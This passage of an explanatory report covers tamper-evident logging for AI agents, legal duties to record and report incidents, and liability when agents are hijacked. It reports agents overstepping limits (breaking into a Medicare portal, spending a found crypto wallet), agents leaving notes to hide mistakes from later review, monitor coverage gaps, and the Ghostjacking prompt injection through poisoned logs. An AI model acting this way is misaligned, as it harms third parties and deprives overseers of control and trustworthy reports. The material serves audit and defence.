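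A more careful employee would also replace b20f with e913 in record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, but no later record contains it, so the log passes the check. In a longer log, the employee would have to recompute the hash stored in every later record, which a program can do quickly.

Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match, and nothing left in the log shows that there was a payment.

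Both tricks fail if someone else holds the latest hash. Suppose the log server sends the latest hash, 5d88, to the wholesaler's outside accountant at 9:46. The shortened log ends in b20f and the rewritten log ends in another value, so neither ending matches the accountant's hash. The accountant needs to store only one short code, which reveals nothing about the suppliers.

Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, which contains one hash computed from all the hashes in the chain. Sharif recommends keeping a copy of that hash in a separate system. The closing record would be missing if someone removed the end of the log, but also if the run crashed. Monitoring software is supposed to add a substitute record after a crash. Without the separate copy of the hash, an investigator may not be able to tell a shortened log from a crashed run.

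Deleting personal data also breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a replacement record that keeps the original's hash so that a checker can accept the break. A dishonest employee could use a tombstone to erase record 2 under the pretext of a privacy request. A checker would see that the record had been deleted but could no longer read the account number.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and witnesses

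A digital signature is a code that the recorder computes from a record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one for an altered record. Signatures therefore reveal changes to records by an intruder or storage company that has the log but not the key. They don't reveal that records are missing from the end of the log, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

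The agent must also not have access to the key. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another proposed format, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own records.

Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Aegis, the gate for tool calls, reaches the highest level. But even a signed chain doesn't stop an operator that holds the signing key from altering the log. The wholesaler could change record 2, recompute the hashes and sign everything again before giving its log to the unpaid supplier's lawyer.

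A Merkle tree makes it practical for outsiders to hold evidence about a large log. The recorder hashes each record in a batch, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The root changes if any record in the batch changes.

With four records A, B, C and D, the recorder hashes A with B and C with D, then hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove that C belongs to the batch, the wholesaler gives an auditor record C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor can compute the root from these without reading the other three records. For a batch of 100 records, the proof needs about seven hashes.

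The root protects against tampering by the operator only if an outside witness holds a copy of it. Otherwise the wholesaler could alter the log and rebuild the tree to match. It could also keep two versions of the log, showing one to its insurer and the other to the supplier. Both would pass every internal check, but only one could match the witness's copy.

| Safeguard | What it prevents or exposes | What can still go unnoticed |
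|---|---|---|
| Store closed to the agent | Direct edits by a hijacked agent | Edits by people who control the store |
| Hash chain | An edit or deletion in the middle | A missing end, or a full recomputation |
| Signatures | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by the key holder, a missing end |
| Merkle tree | Changes to any record in a batch whose root is safe | A tree rebuilt along with its root |
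| Outside witness | A rewrite of older records, or a second version of the log | Changes made before the witness receives the next hash |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several kinds of witness. A timestamping authority can certify when it received a hash, and a transparency log is a public or shared list that its operator can only add to. Both require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. A public blockchain doesn't require this agreement, but it has to remain available. The researchers think write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits. They see a case for a blockchain mainly when companies in a dispute have no neutral party they both accept.

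### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines these methods. It groups events into batches of 100 and links each batch to the one before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, H is the hash function, and the double bar means that the two values are joined before hashing. The recorder publishes the result, Rₜ, on a blockchain. Deleting a whole batch breaks the link to the next one. The contents stay off the blockchain, and the operator can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys.

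The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, adding one safeguard at a time:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

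There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes only to the last event, which, like record 3 in the wholesaler's log, has no record after it. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had already stored the batch's hashes. If an intruder controls the whole machine, the operator needs a copy stored elsewhere to detect that the end of the log is missing.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Each event used 512 bytes instead of 272. Logging the wholesaler's 340 calls would take about 16 milliseconds and 174 kilobytes, not counting the slower steps at the end of each batch.

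Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of records could be changed without detection before each batch is published. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

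The tests used mostly simulated data, with only 38 events from real coding agents, and didn't compare the blockchain with other witnesses. If the operator loses the events, a hash on the blockchain proves that a log existed but can't restore it, so the operator still needs a backup. An operator could also delay publishing a hash to gain time to alter the log, so someone has to watch for late hashes.

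### Standards under discussion

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires within six months. The IETF's page for Sharif's format lists it as an individual submission with no formal standing. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal has the same status and expires on 11 March 2027.

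The IETF has published a more general standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to make signed statements publicly checkable. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists it as a Proposed Standard since June 2026, and a companion document on software interfaces was in the final editing stage. A service following this approach adds each signed statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, so an operator can't later deny that a registered statement existed.

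Several drafts adapt the standard to agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign each record and an independent custodian keep the evidence. That version expired on 15 October. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses an outside log to reveal whether a second version of the records exists or their end is missing. That draft expires on 25 December. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for recording agents' conversations and tool calls, and its February version expired in August.

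Kühlewind and Birkholz list further specifications that are still needed, including shared record formats and a way to pass identifiers between companies. An operator can use hash chains and outside witnesses today, but two companies' logs may still be incompatible.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods shows that the log contains everything the agent did. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because a recorder can protect only the events it receives. If the wholesaler's assistant pays through the bank's website and the harness records only calls to the payment tool, the payment never enters the log, but every hash and signature will still be correct. A hash chain would not have exposed the gap in Copilot's audit log either, because the missing entries were never written.

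Numbering the records reveals a missing one only if the event received a number before its record disappeared. Special hardware could also certify that an unmodified recording program was running, which would make it harder for an operator to switch off logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this certification for future work, and it wouldn't cover actions that bypass the recorder.

The most practical check is to compare the agent's log with records from the services it used. The wholesaler could compare the assistant's payments with the bank statement, its emails with the mail provider's delivery records, and its file operations with the storage service's access log. Suppose the assistant's log contains 18 payments and the bank's records contain 19. The wholesaler would match them by time, amount and account number:

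| Result of the comparison | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Payment in both records, with the same details | The log is correct for this payment |
| Payment only in the bank's records | The assistant used an unlogged route, someone deleted the entry, or an employee made the payment |
| Payment only in the assistant's log | The payment failed or is still pending, or the entry is false |
| Payment in both, with different details | Someone altered a record, or software changed the request on the way |

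The comparison is much easier if the assistant has its own login. If it shares one with the clerk, the extra payment might be the clerk's. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that services tie each record to the agent's own credentials, and that those credentials identify it as an AI agent.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also propose sending a shared identifier with each request, so that an auditor can match records across companies. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight but gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after three companies' agents have handled the request. The auditor could use the linked records to find which agent departed from the user's wishes. But the identifiers can also reveal how large a workflow is and who else took part, so they suggest encrypting them or using different ones for each service.

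Comparing the log with a second record works best for actions that leave a lasting effect, such as payments and sent emails. Reading a file changes nothing, so if the storage service doesn't log reads, there may be no second record. Two logs from the same company may also share a gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among the operators of all the components.

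### Text planted in logs

Even a complete, unaltered log can be dangerous to read with an AI agent, because the agent may follow instructions planted in the outside content that the log records. Hashing preserves those instructions along with everything else.

In August 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack of this kind, called Ghostjacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* explains that Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious web request but copies its text word for word into the log. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows the instructions planted in the log, changes the settings that direct the company's web traffic and email, and reports that it has resolved the issue.

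SC Media reports that the attacker disguises the instructions as data from a security scanner, and that the technique also worked on agents connected to the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* attributes the attack to the agent's trust in its own tools. An operator who is careful with email from strangers may still treat a security log as internal data.

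An attacker can also use planted text to mislead an investigation. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's study of AI agents in security teams, notes that attackers write much of what these agents read in logs. This text can cause agents to miss attacks, follow false leads, or fail to finish their analysis. If the wholesaler gave its log to a second model and asked what had happened at 9:42, the hidden text from the PDF could influence that model too.

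The reviewing agent therefore shouldn't have tools that can change anything. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using ordinary code wherever possible, for example to compare hashes or find an account number, because planted text can't change how it works. If a model has to do part of the review, they suggest recording its prompt and output so an auditor can check its work. At the wholesaler, a program could first find every record with the fraudulent account number, and a person could then read the few emails involved.

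### When there is no log

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for example when someone copies it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part. Each agent gets a secret key. As the agent writes, software slightly changes the next-token probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key.

An auditor with a register of the keys can then calculate xⱼ(a), a score for how well token j fits agent a's pattern. A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over w consecutive tokens, starting at position t:

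f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch of text. A lasting change in its lead over the next-best agent suggests that another agent took over.

*Auditable Agents* reports that a method for tracing text to the agent that wrote it assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in systems of four to six agents. Another test removed all agent names from failure records, so the method had to reconstruct who wrote what before a second step identified the agent responsible for the failure. This process identified the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because knowing who wrote a passage doesn't establish who caused the failure.

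The agents also have to add the signal as they write, so the method doesn't work on text from a system that didn't add it. An operator that rents its model usually can't change the token probabilities without the provider's cooperation. The signal doesn't record tool calls either. The wholesaler has only one assistant, so the method could at most confirm that the assistant wrote the noon summary. Asking the bank would be a better way to find out where the money went.

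## Who has to keep the records, watch the agent and report failures?

Comparing the assistant's log with the bank statement would probably reveal the fraud, but no law on AI requires the wholesaler to compare them, or even to keep the log. Most existing duties depend on what an agent is for and whether it handles personal data. Another set of rules covers only the companies that develop the most capable models.

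### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on records and monitoring, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the deployer, which is the operator, and the provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts its name on it. The provider is often a software vendor that rents its model from another company, the model provider.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they have to do |
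|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Operator | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and pass on serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
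| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Article 12 doesn't list the details a log must contain, except for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A vendor might therefore argue that tool names and times are enough, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct a change of bank details from them. An operator only has to keep logs "under its control", so it doesn't have to keep reasoning that only the model provider can read.

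A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An operator that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after it or the operator becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

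In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

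Many office agents fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, but not processing invoices, sorting mail or writing software. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not on the tools it can call, so even an agent that can transfer all the money out of a company's bank account may not be covered. Even in a listed area, a system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. But an employer that turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the provider's duties as well as its own.

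### Data breaches and frontier developers

The GDPR applies to the wholesaler whatever it uses its agent for. If a security breach leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, the company responsible for the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

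In the invoice fraud, this protection depends on the supplier's legal form. A sole trader's bank details are personal data, so an unauthorised change to them is probably a breach. A limited company's account number usually isn't personal data, so the same fraud against a company might not require any notice.

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 15 days, and two days for the worst incidents, which Fortune (2026) wrongly attributes to Article 55.

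Fortune also reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose its agents' recent misbehaviour. That is probably right, but since January 2026 California has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring if that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hijacked invoice agent would fall well short of both thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into effect on 1 January 2027.

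| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider or operator becomes aware | 2 to 15 days | In practice from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Developer becomes aware | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In force |
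| GDPR, Article 33 | Company responsible for the data | Company becomes aware | 72 hours | In force |
| California, frontier model law | Frontier developer | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| California and New York, data breach laws | Business holding certain personal data | Business discovers the breach | 30 days to tell residents | In force |

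### Voluntary guidance on agents

Guidance on agents goes further than the law, but it is voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends monitoring systems after deployment and telling affected people about incidents. In February 2026, NIST also published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. The agency sought public comment on how agents could log their actions in a way that resists tampering, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

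Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary too. It advises organisations to choose what to log based on what they want to find out, and to prioritise risky activities such as changing database records and making payments. The wholesaler's assistant does both, so an operator that followed the framework would monitor it, even though the AI Act does not require this.

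### No awareness, no deadline

Every deadline in the table starts when a company learns of an incident, so a reporting duty on its own gives an operator a reason not to look for one. If the clerk reads that the assistant handled nineteen invoices with no exceptions, the wholesaler doesn't know of any failure and has nothing to report. Suppose the same planted text hijacks the agents of two companies, but only one company checks its logs and finds the breach. That company has 72 hours to notify the authority, while the other has no deadline.

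Duties to log and monitor might remove that advantage. The job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a good test case because recruitment is a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, the screening system must keep a log, and Article 15 requires the provider to include, where appropriate, measures to detect inputs designed to make the model err. The employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The employer has a fair chance of finding the injection if those instructions include rereading a sample of approved CVs, along with any invisible text. But if they require only watching for errors and complaints, the employer can follow them exactly and notice nothing, because the applicant who benefited won't complain and the other applicants don't know why they were rejected.

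Data protection law goes somewhat further. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly before that point, but it should already have measures for detecting breaches. An operator that never looked may therefore have failed in its duty to protect the data even if it missed no reporting deadline. An authority could act on that failure only after learning of the breach some other way.

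HIPAA, the US law on health data, counts a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The reporting deadline can therefore start to run before anyone notices the breach. Neither Article 73 nor California's frontier law is worded this way. Applying this standard to agents would mean deciding what reasonable diligence requires when a monitor raises hundreds of false alarms for every real hijacking.

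Keeping logs for six months lets the operator investigate a failure that is discovered late, though it doesn't make anyone aware of the failure. The operator would still have the log when the supplier complains after six weeks.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody is known to have planted instructions for it. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent had to find the government's spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, and broke in when it couldn't find the figure. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation.

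The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to put together a timeline. The last entry below comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
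| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age, so OpenAI must have had enough records from the start to reconstruct the breach. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before anyone at OpenAI wrote it up. A duty to keep logs would not have shortened that delay, but live monitoring might have.

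For the other 29 days or more, OpenAI knew but hadn't yet told the agency. According to Bot Mutiny, the company wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, also report that OpenAI admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly. The GDPR and the AI Act let a company that is still investigating send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

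The delayed notice may also have been incomplete. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the agent stole login credentials as well as internal files. If Stanciuc is right, an agency that relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use.

OpenAI's agents made similar visits to three other Australian bodies in June. OpenAI told the Victorian health department about the visits on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The company said its agents took no records about individual patients or crimes.

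Ordinary breach laws are poorly suited to such a case. They usually require the organisation that holds the data, here Services Australia, to report the breach. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Australia's breach law concerns personal information, so it probably didn't apply if the agent took none. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

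### How OpenAI's published cases came to light

OpenAI started publishing cases of misbehaving agents under a new framework in September 2026. It called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The new framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). They are examples of agents taking actions that their developers hadn't authorised, and none is known to have involved injection. Most date from May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. Public accounts explain how the company detected only a few:

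| Case | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address system | A live monitor flagged it | 15 minutes |
| An agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, 26 June | Method not reported | More than two months |
| An agent bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, June | Method not reported; an automated grader didn't consistently flag it | Not reported |
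| An automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation, 6 October | Method not reported | Ten days at most |
| Agents left notes telling later runs to hide mistakes | Method not reported; OpenAI published the notes | Not reported |

The review of old runs that uncovered the Medicare breach probably found many of the others too, since OpenAI learned of three of the four June cases in August or September. The DNS case is the exception, because a person began reviewing it three minutes after the alarm (Rein, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours later, a long time for an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls.

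OpenAI's monitors seem to have failed more because of limited coverage than poor judgement. AINews reports that a monitor for the company's internal coding agents, running on GPT-5.4, flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. But many of the later incidents happened in training and evaluation, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all such traffic and blocked models from the live internet during these runs. The grader in the hospital case, by contrast, scored the agent's answers to a research task, and it marked some of them correct despite the way the agent had obtained the data.

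The reasoning in these cases was unusually revealing. The agent that used the wallet asked itself whether it had permission, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. Rein argues that current agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from reviewers. He also argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as critical to security. An agent following planted text may write nothing so incriminating, so searching old logs may not work as well for finding injections.

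Outsiders also found cases before OpenAI disclosed them. Beginning in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which they used as a message board. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, documented this in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI said it hadn't published the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reports that the collective then identified more affected websites.

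Later in September, the research lab Transluce examined traces that agents had left on the open web and found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of a US Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, add that Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of the other activity to OpenAI. Attribution would be easier if agents identified themselves when they called outside services.

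The European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't check whether the company met the code's deadline. In the US, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

### Outside reviewers

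An outsider with access to a company's records might find failures that the company has missed. Anthropic's experience supports this. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across this set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks.

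Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many unknown cases the method would miss.

METR has also assessed Anthropic's own account of its safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

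That is a warning for operators, who have only the public version when they decide how far to rely on a provider's monitoring. The review is also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR has since gained much closer access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, but it can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most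 informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. These are reasons to want a regulator with legal powers, but METR has still made useful contributions, including the request that led Anthropic to its fourth case. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Financial auditing has standard claims and settled methods for checking them, but the risk of losing control of AI doesn't yet have either, so outsiders need to see the evidence and not just an evaluator's verdict.

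Reviewers without inside access have much less information. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and many are described in too little detail to interpret easily. The count therefore depends more on which companies publish incidents than on which agents misbehave.

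### Access to the provider's logs by contract

The wholesaler can't send evaluators into its model provider's offices, so its access to the provider's records depends mostly on its contract. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep certain information and give it to incident investigators on request. No general law gives the operator of an office agent a right to that information.

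Some laws require suppliers to help with parts of this work. If a model provider processes personal data on the wholesaler's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract under which the provider helps with breach notices and allows audits. The model provider must also report any personal data breach to the wholesaler without undue delay after becoming aware of it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require component suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. EU banks and insurers must have contracts that oblige their technology suppliers to help after an incident and, where the service supports a critical function, to allow inspections.

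These rules leave gaps in reporting after an injection. If the model provider's classifier flags a PDF and blocks the attack before any personal data leaks, the provider may have no legal duty to tell the wholesaler, which may never learn that somebody is sending it hostile invoices. A provider may also keep quiet about faults in its own records, as Microsoft did with the gap in Copilot's audit log. The contract would have to require notice in both cases.

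The contract should also cover how long the provider keeps records. If the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, the wholesaler needs either a longer period or a right to stop deletion when it suspects a problem, though that right helps only if it suspects the problem before the prompts are deleted. If the provider won't release the model's raw reasoning, it could agree to show the relevant part to an independent investigator.

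A small company can rarely negotiate such terms with a large model provider, but it can still save every prompt, tool call and result that passes through its own harness, and read them without anyone's permission.

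## Who answers for the harm when an agent was hijacked?

Good records may let the wholesaler prove what caused a fraud, but not who should bear the loss. Suppose the assistant reads a PDF invoice with hidden text, replaces a supplier's account number and prepares a payment of €40,000. A finance manager clicks "approve", the payment service sends the money, and the attacker empties the account the same day. Reruns with and without the hidden text show that the text caused the change, but five parties could still be held responsible.

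### Five parties, one payment

| Party | Argument for holding it responsible | Evidence the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Planted the text to steal money | The original email, the identity of the account holder, a link between the two |
| Operator (the wholesaler) | Let an agent that reads strangers' mail change bank details and make payments | The assistant's permissions, earlier alarms, the cost of the checks it left out |
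| Model provider | Supplied a model that obeys text in documents, or overstated its resistance | Test results on similar attacks, what it told customers, which model handled the step |
| Tool vendor (the payment service) | Ignored a warning sign or didn't pass it on | The request it received, any mismatch between name and account, the reply it sent |
| Approving employee (the manager) | Approved a payment that a careful person would have refused | The exact approval screen, the time available, the number of other requests |

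The attacker is most clearly to blame, but victims often can't find the attacker or recover the money, so the dispute is usually among the other four and the unpaid supplier.

The supplier has the simplest claim, because it delivered the goods and a debtor who pays a thief normally still owes the debt. That may change if the supplier's carelessness helped the fraudster. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a buyer paid $736,225 for cars to a hacker who was using the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which company had been better placed to prevent the fraud. No AI was involved, but the same question could decide a case in which the poisoned invoice came from the supplier's hacked mailbox.

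The wholesaler's claim against the model provider depends on whether the hijacking was a known limitation or a fault. Published injection rates support both sides, because they show that the provider knew the model could fail and that it warned its customers. The wholesaler would have a better case if the provider had promised a particular safeguard and its records showed that the safeguard was off.

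The payment service's liability may depend on the reply it sent. Since October 2025, EU law has required payment providers in the euro area to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and to report any mismatch. If the service skipped a required check, it may have to refund the money. If it reported a mismatch and the wholesaler's harness passed the warning only to the hijacked assistant, the service has a good defence.

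The manager's position is different because employers are generally responsible to outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work. Blaming the manager may lead to a warning or dismissal, but it rarely gets the supplier paid.

### Can an operator blame its agent?

Air Canada tried a version of this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its website chatbot had told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved a wrong answer, with no tool calls and no attacker.

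California's AB 316 is stronger authority on operators. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that others were at fault. The wholesaler therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the assistant chose to pay the thief, but it could argue that an attacker tricked the assistant in a way nobody could have expected. That argument is weak for ordinary prompt injection, which security agencies have publicly warned about, so a court would probably look at the wholesaler's precautions. The statute only removes a defence, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or another ordinary ground for liability.

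A hijacked agent can also commit its operator to a contract. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If planted text made the wholesaler's assistant order 900 pallets of printer paper from an innocent seller, the wholesaler might have to argue that the order was a mistake rather than deny placing it.

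A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, would go further by barring AI models from owning property, entering contracts or being a party to a lawsuit. It would also bar defendants from arguing that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. These rules would prevent companies from shifting responsibility to software that cannot pay damages.

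### Product liability in the EU

The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with causes that a victim can't see. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

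The wholesaler could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A supplier who is a sole trader is a natural person, but their claim would also fail, because the directive covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Its preamble states that purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself.

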